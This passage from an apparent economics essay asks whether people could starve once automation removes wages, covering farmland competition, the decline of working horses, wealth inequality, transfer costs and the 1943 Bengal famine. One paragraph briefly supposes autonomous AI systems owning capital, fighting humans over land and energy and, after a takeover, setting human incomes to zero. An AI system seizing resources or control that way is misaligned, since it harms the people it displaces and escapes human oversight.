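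The ethanol rule diverted 5% of staple calories, which was enough to raise prices by 20 to 30%, so 5% of cropland is a reasonable yardstick for serious competition. Solar panels covering that much land, about 80 million hectares, would generate 80,000 terawatt-hours a year. That is 80 times the projected use of data centres in 2030 and more than twice the electricity the world generates today. Data centres would reach that level in the early 2060s if their use keeps doubling about every five years, or in 2036 if it doubled every year from 2030 on.

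The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It assumes every solar panel displaces a crop, but developers can build in deserts, on roofs or at sea, or use nuclear power instead. It also leaves out rising crop yields. On the other hand, a fully automated economy would need power and land for robots, factories and mines as well as computers. Shortages could also appear locally long before they appear worldwide. Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity but already use more than a fifth of Ireland's.

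Farmland would have to become far more expensive before its price alone could starve anyone. American farmers pay about $400 a year to rent a hectare of cropland, which can grow enough grain for 16 people, so the land for one person's grain costs about seven cents a day. Rent would have to rise about sixteenfold to add a dollar a day to each person's food costs. That increase would be disastrous for someone living on $2 a day, though most people in rich countries would find it only a nuisance.

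Electricity buyers could conceivably outbid farmers for land. At three cents per kilowatt-hour, a hectare of solar panels produces electricity worth $30,000 a year, while a hectare of wheat yielding four tonnes at $250 a tonne brings in $1,000. Most of the $30,000 currently pays for the panels. If panels became very cheap, competition between solar farms would normally pass the savings on to customers. The savings would go to landowners as higher rent only once suitable empty land ran out, and farmers would then have to match that rent.

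### What could make food cheaper

The same technology would also lower the cost of growing food. Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, but they can use electricity instead, so abundant solar power could make fertiliser cheap. Solar power could also pump and desalinate water for irrigation. Robots that plant, weed and harvest would remove most of the wages from the price of a meal.

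Many of the world's poorest people work on farms, so automated farming would take income away from some of the people who most need cheap food. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates that by 1960 tractors had reduced the labour American farms needed by the equivalent of about 1.7 million workers. Tractors also freed so much land for other crops and livestock that they almost certainly lowered the prices of both, which added to farmers' distress between the wars. Most of the displaced workers could find jobs in towns, which would not be possible under full automation.

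Food can also be made without farmland. Some bacteria feed on hydrogen, which electricity can split from water, and a few companies already sell protein powder made from them. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food energy, which is optimistic, a person would need about 4,900 kilowatt-hours a year. A solar farm could supply that from 50 square metres, a twelfth of the land needed to feed that person on grain. At three cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 41 cents a day, half the price of today's cheapest starchy diet. The equipment would add to that cost, and nobody could live on protein powder alone.

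This technology would limit how far scarce farmland could raise the price of food. But it would also tie the cost of survival to the price of electricity, the resource data centres need most. If their owners bid the price up to 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, the same food would cost at least $4 a day. Replacing all of the world's farms would take about 40,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than the world now generates, so the technology couldn't feed everyone quickly.

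### What happened to working horses

Machines have already made one large group of workers, horses and mules, redundant. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced mounted messengers. But the number on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, by Olmstead and Rhode's count, and fell below 3 million by 1960. Over the same period the number of tractors rose to more than 4.5 million.

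*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives the number of animals through these decades. *Cropland-acreage harvested and indexes of cropland use and production per acre* (Olmstead and Rhode) records how much land grew feed for horses and mules, including those in cities and mines.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Cropland growing feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 90 million acres |
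| 1930 | 19.1 million | 65 million acres |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 43 million acres |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 19 million acres |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 7 million acres |

At the peak in 1915, feed for horses and mules took up 93 million acres, more than a quarter of the cropland Americans harvested. Farm horses and mules also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture. Most of this land later fed people, dairy cows and beef cattle.

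The replacement of horses by tractors is a precedent for a collapse in wages, not for competition over resources. Tractors ran on fuel from underground, so each horse they replaced freed about three acres for other uses, and feed became cheaper. The real price of a mature horse also fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Olmstead and Rhode observe that the tractor thus made horses more competitive for a time, which helps to explain why farmers used both for decades. Farmers still gave up horses eventually because the value of the animals' work fell further than the cost of keeping them.

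*Learning more from horse employment history*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks how this was possible when feed was getting cheaper. Part of the answer may be that horses also needed human care. According to Olmstead and Rhode, American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses in 1944, or more than 60 hours per animal. Tractors didn't need care on days when they weren't used, and they could do more work in the few days when the soil was right for planting.

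The horse population fell mainly because owners bred fewer of them. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a mature horse with the cost of raising a colt. When the ratio of price to cost fell permanently by 10%, the number of colts per horse fell by about 7 to 9%. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper article from the 1920s, reported that only about half as many colts were born in 1924 as in 1918. By 1931 breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to keep numbers steady. The average age of the remaining horses rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935.

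Some owners sold their animals instead. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part payment for tractors and shipped them to the South, where few farmers had tractors yet. Other owners sent their animals to slaughter. In 1940, the number slaughtered in federally inspected plants was 6% of the number that disappeared from farms. In 1956 it was 49%, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Csorba's annual figures add up to about 3.4 million animals slaughtered between 1940 and 1958, or 30% of the total fall in numbers.

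Horses without an owner fared worse. *The Vanishing "Cayuse"*, an old newspaper item quoting a government livestock statistician, reports that most states were letting local authorities round up and sell half-wild horses from the western range if nobody claimed them or paid tax on them. Processing plants were turning these horses into chicken feed and dog biscuits.

### How far the comparison with people holds

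Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, made the comparison famous. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he warned that the market would no longer turn labour-saving technology into shorter hours at higher pay, as it once had. He added that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. In a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), later reposted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that workers can delay being replaced by accepting lower pay, just as smaller rations of oats for horses could have delayed the tractor. The delay is temporary because the machines keep improving and a horse's ration can't be cut indefinitely.

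Leontief did not conclude that people would starve. He wrote that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress could have put the 20 million unemployed animals out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. For people, he expected the solution to be shorter working hours combined with income from outside the labour market, such as social security.

In a 2006 draft of *A Farewell to Alms*, his history of the world economy, the economic historian Gregory Clark observed that unskilled workers gained more than anyone else from the Industrial Revolution, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. Horses had also been workers who offered only brute strength, and they were slaughtered once their work was worth less than their feed. According to a fuller version of the passage, quoted on the web page *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, the number of working horses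 in England peaked at 3.25 million as late as 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. There was always a wage at which they could all have stayed employed, but it "did not pay for their feed".

*Jobs threatened by machines* (Porter, 2016) reports that most economists reject the analogy between workers and horses. It cites Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard, who thought it unlikely that millions of workers were headed for the glue factory. Rogoff's doubt is partly about whether people will become redundant at all. Even if they do, they differ from horses in ways that affect whether they survive.

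Horses were property, so their owners could lawfully kill them once they were no longer profitable to feed, whereas killing an unemployed person is murder. Even so, many farmers kept old horses after buying a tractor, which Olmstead and Rhode attribute partly to affection. In 1999 the country again had 5.3 million horses, nearly all of them for recreation. A population with no economic use and no rights can therefore survive if enough people are fond of it, although the later growth in riding horses did not help the horses that had pulled ploughs.

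Owners also controlled breeding, which is the main reason the number of horses could fall so far with comparatively little killing. The decline took 42 years, longer than almost any horse lives, so nearly every horse alive in 1918 would have died by 1960 anyway. People are also having fewer children in much of the world, but a similarly gentle decline in their numbers would take most of a century. In some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse within a few years, and lower birth rates would not help the people already alive when that happened.

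Brynjolfsson and McAfee emphasise that people, unlike horses, can vote, revolt and own capital. If machines drove up the price of farmland, for example, people who owned it could use the extra rent to buy the more expensive food. But they also quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5% of total wealth.

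## What could people live on without wages?

In a 2013 exam answer on the economics website Econlib, Bryan Caplan imagined an AI that substitutes perfectly for human labour and costs nothing to copy. While a patent protects the AI, wages fall but stay above zero, because the patent holder restricts supply to keep the price up. When the patent expires, wages fall to zero. Output per person soars, but all of it goes to the owners of land, capital and other assets. Caplan concluded that people who have only their labour to sell "will starve without charity or tax-funded redistribution".

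Half of the world's people own too little to live on for long at today's returns. They could grow food and trade among themselves, but only if they had land. Transfers look far more promising, at least arithmetically. Paying everyone $3 a day would cost about 5% of world output now, and about 0.5% if output rose tenfold.

### Who owns property

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

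Wealth is even more unequal across the world as a whole. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest tenth of people own three-quarters of the wealth and the poorest half own 2%. Fewer than 60,000 multimillionaires own three times as much as the poorest half.

People with modest wealth also tend to own assets that would probably gain little from automation. Real estate makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, mostly the homes they live in. Trammell and Patel call a cheap house almost uniquely ill-suited to benefit, because nobody needs it to make robots, computers or energy. Little of its value is in the land, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The house still provides shelter, so its owner can get by on less income than a tenant. But it doesn't provide food, and its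 resale value may fall just when she needs to sell.

Shares in companies should do much better, though small investors cannot buy some of them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, and they include many of the fastest-growing AI companies. In the comments under Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* endorsed a bleaker view, in which rapid change creates new kinds of capital, AI systems are better than people at choosing which kinds to buy, and the human share of all capital falls to roughly zero.

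Trammell and Patel calculate that the American Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 if everybody's wealth became equally productive and wages stopped mattering. They think about 0.95 is more realistic because people own such different assets. The highest recorded national figure is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But a Gini coefficient doesn't measure whether anyone goes hungry. Someone who owns a millionth of the average fortune might live well in a rich enough economy, but someone who owns nothing gets no income from property however large the economy becomes.

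### How long small savings would last

A person can live on savings indefinitely if the return covers her expenses. Otherwise the money runs out after

t = −ln(1 − rS/c) ÷ r

years, where S is her savings, c is what she spends in a year and r is the return after inflation, assuming that she spends steadily and the return accrues continuously. With no return at all, the money lasts S/c years.

People in the poorer half of the world have an average wealth of €6,500 ($7,550), according to Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). The table shows how long that would last at $3 a day, compared with a smaller sum and the $50,000 of the worker in a rich country described earlier.

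| Return | $1,000 at $3 a day | $7,550 at $3 a day | $50,000 at $10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 months | 6.9 years | 5 years |
| 5% | 11 months | 8.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 10% | 11 months | 11.7 years | 6.9 years |
| 20% | 12 months | indefinitely | indefinitely |
| 50% | 15 months | indefinitely | indefinitely |

Ordinary investment returns would barely help people without wages, but very high returns would give anyone with a few thousand dollars enough to live on. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to raise returns to a large multiple of 5%, in which case the lower rows would apply. Someone with $1,000 would still need a return of about 110% to live on the income.

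However, the table makes most poor people look better off than they would be. The $7,550 is an average that includes homes, fields and animals, which won't earn 20% a year just because robot factories do. Many people in the poorer half own far less than that, and even with the full $7,550, a mother feeding herself and two children would run out in 2.3 years if it earned nothing. High interest rates would also make borrowing ruinous. At 100% interest, a person who borrowed enough to live on $3 a day for a year would owe twice that amount by the end of it.

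People also could not rebuild their savings by working. Someone who sells her shares today to pay for an operation can earn the money back, but if she sold them after wages collapsed, she and her descendants would permanently lose the income from those shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might therefore have to limit how fast people can spend their assets, much as Americans cannot withdraw their Social Security when they are young.

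All of this assumes that private property will still be respected. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. If property rights fail, people could starve because of expropriation instead of lost wages.

### Could the excluded trade with one another?

Several of Caplan's readers thought he had overlooked a way for people to survive. One argued on Econlib that if machine owners no longer wanted people's labour, people would still have a reason to work for each other, so their wages would be low but not zero. Another imagined two economies side by side, in one of which people with only their labour and a little capital traded mostly with each other. This reader preferred that outcome because "everyone gets to live".

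People without jobs could certainly cut each other's hair, teach each other's children and nurse each other's parents. None of that produces food. To see what would, take the invented economy from earlier, with 100 workers and 9,900 machines, and include its land in the formula:

Y = √(N × (M + L))

N is the fraction of the land in use, M is the number of machines, and L is the number of workers. When all the land is in use, landowners receive 50 units of output. The 100 workers together earn 0.5 units but need 2 to stay alive.

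Suppose the workers leave and set up on their own without machines. If they own no land, they have to rent it at the price machine owners would pay, which is 0.5 units for each 1% of the land. They do best by renting 1%. They grow 1 unit on it, pay half of that in rent and keep 0.5, the same as they earned before. If they rented 4%, they would grow the 2 units they need but owe all of it in rent.

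If they own that 4%, they keep the 2 units and survive. They could do better by renting the land to the machine owners for 2 units and continuing to work for their 0.5. They survive because they own the land, and setting up a separate economy adds nothing.

Real farmers would also need seed, tools and fertiliser. Before synthetic fertiliser and modern seed, a hectare typically yielded about one tonne of grain, a quarter of today's world average. At that yield, a person needs about 2,500 square metres to grow enough calories. Feeding 8.3 billion people would therefore take about 2.1 billion hectares, far more than the world's cropland. Farming outside the machine economy might support a minority with good land, but not everyone. Farmers who wanted fertiliser from outside would have to sell something the machine owners wanted.

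Keeping the land might also be difficult. An owner who grows her own food but has no income can still owe property tax or medical bills. If she sells a field to pay them, she will probably never be able to buy it back. Many people would have no land to begin with, and foreigners own much of the valuable property and resources in some poor countries. According to Trammell and Patel, foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

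*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a September 2026 survey by the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, describes a larger version of the two economies. In its "dual human-TAI economy" (TAI is transformative AI), autonomous AI systems own a growing share of the capital while people run a slower economy of their own. Incomes among people could become fairly equal again. But this depends on the AI systems respecting human property, and the two economies may come into conflict over land, energy and minerals. If the AI systems won such a conflict, they could set human incomes at any level, including zero, and any deaths that followed would be the result of an AI takeover rather than economic exclusion.

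### How far charity would go

Another of Caplan's readers calculated that little generosity would be needed. If the typical rich person became 1,000 times richer than the typical person is today, giving away 1% would leave them with 990 times today's typical income and support ten poor people for every rich one at today's standard of living.

The same reasoning applies to a much smaller group of donors. American billionaires own around $6 trillion. If they gave 1% of it to the world's population, each person would receive about $7, enough for two days at $3 a day. After eight doublings of their wealth, the same 1% would come to about $1,850 each, enough for more than a year and a half at the same rate. After 16 doublings, it would be nearly $500,000 each.

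The time needed depends on how fast the fortunes grow. The World Inequality Lab reports that the wealth of billionaires and centimillionaires (people with at least 100 million) has grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s. At that rate it doubles every nine years, so eight doublings take 72 years. If wealth doubled every year, eight doublings would take eight years, and people with no other income might not survive even that long. Cheap food would shorten the time needed, while competition for land or electricity could lengthen it.

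Large fortunes may also grow faster than people give them away. Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts and foundations to receive an increasing share of income in an automated economy, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American law requires foundations to spend 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that earned a 50% annual return on its assets could comply and still keep nine-tenths of that income, so it might become very rich while giving away a small fraction of what it could afford.

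Another of Caplan's readers made the standard economic objection to relying on charity. Anyone who wants everyone kept alive benefits when somebody else pays for it, which makes it a public good. Each donor can therefore hope that others will give, so voluntary gifts fall short. This is a reason to use taxes even if most rich people want nobody to starve.

### What a transfer to everyone would cost

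Three dollars a day for everyone comes to about $9 trillion a year, or 5% of world output of roughly $175 trillion, both in international dollars. Income data give a similar share. The World Inequality Lab puts average income in North America and Oceania at €125 a day after adjusting for prices, about three times the world average, and three dollars a day is around 6% of the world average.

After a tenfold rise in output, the cost would fall to about 0.5% of world output. Three dollars a day is far too little to live on in rich countries, though. Giving everyone ten thousand dollars a year would take 47% of world output today, which is plainly out of reach, but under 5% after a tenfold rise.

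Most people don't need such a transfer now, because they have wages. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates the cost of helping only those who need one. If governments knew exactly how far each household fell below the World Bank's old line of $2.15 a day, they could make up the difference for 0.08% of world output. They don't know this, because household surveys cover only about one person in 10,000 to 100,000. So the researchers trained algorithms on surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people. The algorithms predict a household's living standard from things an official can check, such as what its house is made of, and set its payment accordingly.

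Cutting extreme poverty from 13% to 1% of the population in those 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year. That is four times what it would cost with perfect information, but 19% of the cost of a basic income at the poverty line. The researchers extrapolate a cost of $304 billion for the whole world, or 0.28% of global output. Using the newer $3 poverty line raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64%. If the cost rose by the same proportion everywhere, the world total would be just under 0.5% of output.

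These programmes would still leave 1% of the world's population, about 83 million people, below the line. They would also work less well after a collapse in wages. A worker who lost her income last month still has the same brick walls and metal roof, so an algorithm trained while people had jobs would wrongly classify her as able to support herself. Once nearly everyone needs help, targeting the poor also saves little money. The researchers already see this in some of the poorest countries, where paying everyone costs little more than the best targeted programme. Korinek and Juelfs make the same point about economic redundancy, so they prefer an unconditional basic income. They also reject benefits that depend on working, because these would exclude people when no job pays enough to live on.

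Extreme poverty has persisted even though ending it is affordable. By the World Inequality Lab's comparisons, development aid is already about a third of a percent of world output, slightly more than the targeted transfers would cost. But much of that aid pays for other things, and the researchers say that their estimate assumes new money, not money diverted from existing programmes. The World Inequality Lab calculates that a minimum tax on billionaires and centimillionaires could raise between 0.45% and 1.11% of world output. That would cover most or all of the cost at the $3 line if governments were willing to levy the tax and send much of the revenue abroad.

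### Which taxes would still raise money

Governments now raise much of their revenue from wages, and a transfer that depends on taxing wages would fail along with them. Growiec and colleagues compare the alternatives in a simple model:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

K is physical capital, including computers and robots. H is human thinking, AI is software, and the function G combines H and AI into instructions for the machines. Machines and instructions are useless without each other.

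As long as some essential tasks need a person, human thinking is scarce and earns a substantial share of income. Once software can do every task, its owners can copy it onto all the available hardware. Software becomes plentiful, and an extra copy earns little without a machine to run on. Hardware is then the scarce input, and its share of income rises towards 100% while the shares earned by human work and software fall towards zero.

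This is why Growiec and colleagues conclude that only claims on income from capital would keep reducing inequality. A "token tax" on the use of AI models might work well at first, because a few companies own the best software and could earn a lot during the transition. But its base shrinks relative to the economy, while the base of a tax on computers, robots and other capital keeps pace. In the model, once all income comes from capital, taxing that income at 50% and sharing the proceeds equally halves the spread of incomes relative to the average.

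A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has adopted one permanently, but that in experiments such payments have generally improved well-being and done little to discourage work. They recommend tying the payment to income from capital, since a fixed sum would become irrelevant as the economy grew. Owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for slower increases in the payment.

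Universal basic capital would give everyone a claim on capital. In one proposal, large firms would have to transfer some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to the population. Payments would grow with the capital stock without politicians having to raise them. Growiec and colleagues insist that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these claims, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

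That restriction would also stop a hungry person from selling her future income for a month's food. But if the firms paid no dividends, someone who couldn't sell her share could starve while owning a valuable asset. Shareholders may want firms to reinvest all their profits when reinvestment earns enormous returns, so the fund would need a duty to pay out cash. The fund would not have to be very large. If output rose tenfold and capital earned nearly all of it, a fund that owned 5% of the world's capital and paid out all its income could give each person about $10,000 a year.

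Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan to cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. This resembles a tax on capital that funds a basic income, but it's harder to evade because firms pay before they build. Consumption taxes may work well during the transition, when revenue from wage taxes is falling but people still buy most of what the economy makes. They would raise less if AI systems used much of the output for their own purposes.

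The main practical problem with taxing capital is that it can move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she puts all new investment in the other country, it takes around a decade at an interest rate of 5% before she has twice as much there as in the first. At 100% it takes one year. Robots would also let factories operate far from skilled workers. Countries that wanted to tax capital heavily would need an agreement with each other, and a country that stayed out could attract so much investment that it outgrew the rest.

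Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't make it scarcer. But Trammell and Patel point out that natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and a tax on them cannot raise more than that. They conclude that such a tax would not be enough to contain inequality.

However, containing inequality takes far more money than keeping people alive. Giving everyone three dollars a day would now cost about 5% of output, which would use up all the income from natural resources. If output rose tenfold, the same transfer would cost 0.5% of it, so a 10% tax on natural resource income would be enough, provided that this income's share of output did not fall. Even the token tax might be enough. If software earned just 2% of output in that larger economy, a 25% tax on those earnings would pay for the transfer.

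The difference also affects how governments should adjust a basic income over time. Growiec and colleagues measure success by the spread of incomes. An equal payment to everyone doesn't in itself change that spread, because the gaps between people stay the same. But it determines whether someone with no other income eats or starves. To keep that person alive, the payment has to rise with the price of food, water and shelter, whether or not it keeps up with the income of robot owners. A payment tied to average prices could fall short if electronics became cheaper while food became more expensive.

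A land tax would also need careful design, because a family that lives on what it grows may have no cash to pay it. The tax would rise as machine owners bid up the value of the family's field, and if the government kept the revenue, the family could lose its last means of support. If the government instead shared the revenue equally among everyone, any family whose land was worth less per person than the average would get back more than it paid.

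### How much waste a rich economy could tolerate

Some of the money moved through taxes and benefits is lost to administration, fraud and avoidance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) examines how much these losses would matter after a sudden leap in AI. The paper is mainly about why AI stocks are so expensive, but an extension of its model considers transfers from the owners of AI to a typical household. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write the whole paper except the preface and most of one appendix.

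In the extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold, but the household's share drops from 70% to 3.5%, so without transfers its consumption halves. If the government taxes the AI owners' consumption at 30%, wastes 27% of what it collects and gives the rest to the household, the household consumes 3.5 times as much as before the leap.

Even if the government wasted 90% instead of 27%, the same equations have the household consuming about nine-tenths of what it did originally. In an economy this rich, people could survive a very inefficient government as long as it collected the tax and paid some of it out. The model has only one household, though, so it can't show whether the waste falls on particular people. A programme that lost 10% of its money might pay everyone slightly less, which would harm nobody seriously, or it might never reach a tenth of the population, which could leave those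 people with nothing.

### The case for expecting plenty

Barnett and colleagues are among the most confident that people would do well without wages. They expect trillions of digital workers and robots, and call a tenfold rise in GDP "a very conservative estimate". If American tax revenue rose in proportion, they write, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They also expect even small amounts of capital to fund a comfortable retirement. Their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for engineering jobs at Mechanize, their automation company. This gives them an interest in the conclusion, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

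Paying $150,000 a year to each of some 267 million American adults would cost about $40 trillion a year, or roughly 13% of a GDP ten times today's. Many rich countries already spend a larger share than that on pensions, health care and other social programmes, so the country could afford the payment if output grew that much. It is harder to assume that tax revenue would grow in proportion to output. Most federal revenue now comes from taxes on pay, and these would shrink along with wages. To collect ten times as much, Congress would have to replace them with taxes on the owners of capital, who could move their money abroad and would have more of it than ever.

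Barnett and colleagues expect adults to go through a change like the one that took children out of work. Mechanisation made families rich enough to stop sending children to work, and society came to see childhood as a time for school and play. But those children had parents with growing wages to support them, and a generation of redundant adults would need somebody else to support them.

Their other precedent is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. They compare machines to the migrants and all of humanity to the citizens. Qatar shows that a population can live very well on income it doesn't work for. But its citizens receive that income because they belong to the state that controls the country's gas, and most residents don't qualify.

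## Have people starved because they could not buy food that existed?

People have starved close to food they could not afford. Bangladesh had more grain per person in 1974 than in any other year from 1971 to 1975, yet a famine that year killed at least 26,000 people and perhaps more than a million. The Bengal famine of 1943 probably killed two million or more, but historians disagree about how much rice the province had. Both crises were temporary, whereas the handloom weavers of Britain and India permanently lost their earning power to machines, and many became very poor. There is no good evidence that the weavers died in large numbers, but nobody kept the records that would show whether they did.

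### Sen's entitlement approach

In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) explained famine by starting with what each person could lawfully obtain, whereas earlier explanations started with the amount of food in a country. A person's endowment is what they own, including their ability to work. Their exchange entitlement is the set of bundles of goods they could obtain with that endowment by selling things, working for pay, growing crops or claiming benefits. If none of those bundles contains enough food, they will starve unless somebody gives them some.

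A farmer whose own crop fails suffers what Sen calls a direct entitlement failure. A person suffers a trade entitlement failure when what they sell no longer buys enough food. Some people, such as Ethiopian herders, are exposed to both. They eat what their animals produce but also sell animals to buy grain, which gives them more calories for the money.

For someone who sells only one thing, the most food they can buy is

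F = q × p ÷ p_f

where q is the amount they sell, p is its price and p_f is the price of food. For a labourer, q is the number of days worked and p is the daily wage. He can therefore go hungry because he finds less work, because the work pays less or because food costs more.

Suppose farmers bring 3,000 kg of rice to market each month, and 100 labourers each earn 60 coins a month and spend it all on rice. The price settles at 2 coins per kilogram, and each labourer buys 30 kg. Then the army hires half of the labourers to build an airfield and triples their pay.

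| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rice for sale | 3,000 kg | 3,000 kg |
| Total spending | 6,000 coins | 12,000 coins |
| Price per kilogram | 2 coins | 4 coins |
| Rice bought by each airfield worker | 30 kg | 45 kg |
| Rice bought by each remaining labourer | 30 kg | 15 kg |

If a person needs 20 kg a month, the 50 remaining labourers are starving, though the harvest and their wages are the same as before. A labourer whose wage fell to 30 coins while rice stayed at 2 coins a kilo could also buy only 15 kg. A sharecropper, who works someone else's land for a share of the crop, would be safe in both cases because he is paid in rice.

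Nobody in the example breaks the law. Sen points out that people died in Bengal outside well-stocked food shops guarded by the state, and that the law was upholding property rights when it kept them out. His approach leaves out looting and other illegal transfers. It also explains starvation better than it explains deaths, since epidemics cause many, and sometimes most, famine deaths.

Sen thought that social security, rather than wealth, protected rich countries from trade entitlement failure. Unemployment in Britain and America was high when he wrote, and he thought it would have caused widespread starvation there without social security.

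### Bengal in 1943

Bengal was a province of British India with about 60 million people. Japan's conquest of Burma in early 1942 cut off a small but regular supply of rice. In October a cyclone struck the coast, followed by floods and a fungal disease. The main winter crop was 83% of its average over the previous four years, according to official estimates. The government was also spending heavily on the war and printing money to pay for it.

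In Calcutta, the wholesale price of a maund of rice (about 37 kg) rose from 13 or 14 rupees in December 1942 to 37 rupees in August 1943. Farm wages lagged far behind. Sen reconstructed them for one district, Birbhum, from the logbooks of a farm and a dairy. The figures below are indexed to December 1941 = 100.

| Month | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice a day's wage could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
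| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 38 |
| February 1943 | 179 | 135 | 75 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 79 |

By May a day's work bought less than a quarter of the rice it had bought 17 months earlier. Other people who had to buy their food did badly too. A barber in the same district could get less than a fifth as much rice for a haircut as before.

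A large survey of rural families found that 4.6% of those living on farm labour became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3% of peasants and sharecroppers. Fishermen had the highest rate, 9.6%, partly because the authorities had cleared much of the river country of boats able to carry more than ten people, so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them. That was closer to the state seizing property than to economic exclusion. A smaller survey, of five villages in Faridpur district, found that 40% of farm labourers' families had been "wiped off" during 1943, compared with 6% of the families of peasants and sharecroppers.

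Calcutta's industrial workers fared much better. The government considered them essential to the war, and official and employers' schemes guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependants. To supply the city, the government bought rice in the countryside at market prices, which raised the price for villagers. Starving people walked to Calcutta, and by October at least 100,000 sick and destitute migrants were there.

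Estimates of the death toll range from 1.5 million to about 4 million. The official Famine Inquiry Commission chose the lowest figure, but W. R. Aykroyd, the member mainly responsible for that estimate, later thought it too low. Sen used the Commission's own method and calculated about 3 million. According to *Academics contest Amartya Sen's "facts" on famine*, a web page hostile to Sen, the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna suggested in 1991 that his figure was 50% too high, which would put the toll at about 2 million. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* gives more than 2 million. Many of the victims died of cholera, malaria or smallpox. Deaths peaked in December 1943, although a day's wage then bought three times as much rice as in May.

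### Was there enough rice?

Sen argued that Bengal's food supply had not fallen enough to explain the famine. By his calculation, the rice available in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above the level of 1941, when there was no famine. After he added wheat and allowed for population growth, the supply per person was still 9% higher than in 1941. He called the 1943 famine a "boom famine", in which war spending enriched some people and left others unable to afford food.

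In letters to the *New York Review of Books* in 2011, the historian Mark Tauger argued that these figures came mainly from forecasts made before the harvest and missed the damage from the fungal disease brown spot. Plant scientists had found the 1942 strain exceptionally virulent, and the weather had helped it spread throughout the province. Sen replied that he had used the Commission's corrected figures, not the raw forecasts, and that the scientists had measured crops at only two research stations in a province of 27 districts. But Tauger had also said that the correction changed the estimated area under rice, while the yield per acre still came from the forecasts. Sen explained how officials estimated yields, but he did not show that anyone measured them across Bengal after the disease struck.

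*'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (Ó Gráda, 2010) found little evidence that traders were hiding large amounts of rice. Officials at the time believed they were and sent thousands of people to search for hoards. In August, 2,850 officers visited 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah over two days and found almost nothing that counted as a hoard. Only 43 of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July concerned rice, so the authorities could evidently catch people who hoarded other goods. After a good harvest at the end of 1943, the price of rice fell less than one would expect if traders had also been releasing hidden stocks.

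Ó Gráda concludes that the shortage was real. Even in a normal year, Bengal's rice supplied less than 2,000 kilocalories a day for each adult man or the equivalent. Estimates of the shortage varied widely. One leading merchant put it at a million tons, about a ninth of what the province needed. In February 1943 a minister gave production and needs figures that implied a gap of about a quarter, not counting imports or stocks left over from the previous year.

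Grain from outside Bengal could have covered a shortage of that size. In June 1943, rice cost about 30 rupees a maund in one Bengali market and about 6 in Sind, in the west of India, but wartime controls and export bans kept the cheaper rice from reaching Bengal. Bengal was supposed to receive 370,000 tons from other provinces in a year but received only 44,000 in the first seven months. The war cabinet in London turned down repeated pleas for ships to carry grain to India, and at the end of July it offered only token amounts. Ó Gráda blames the famine on these wartime priorities.

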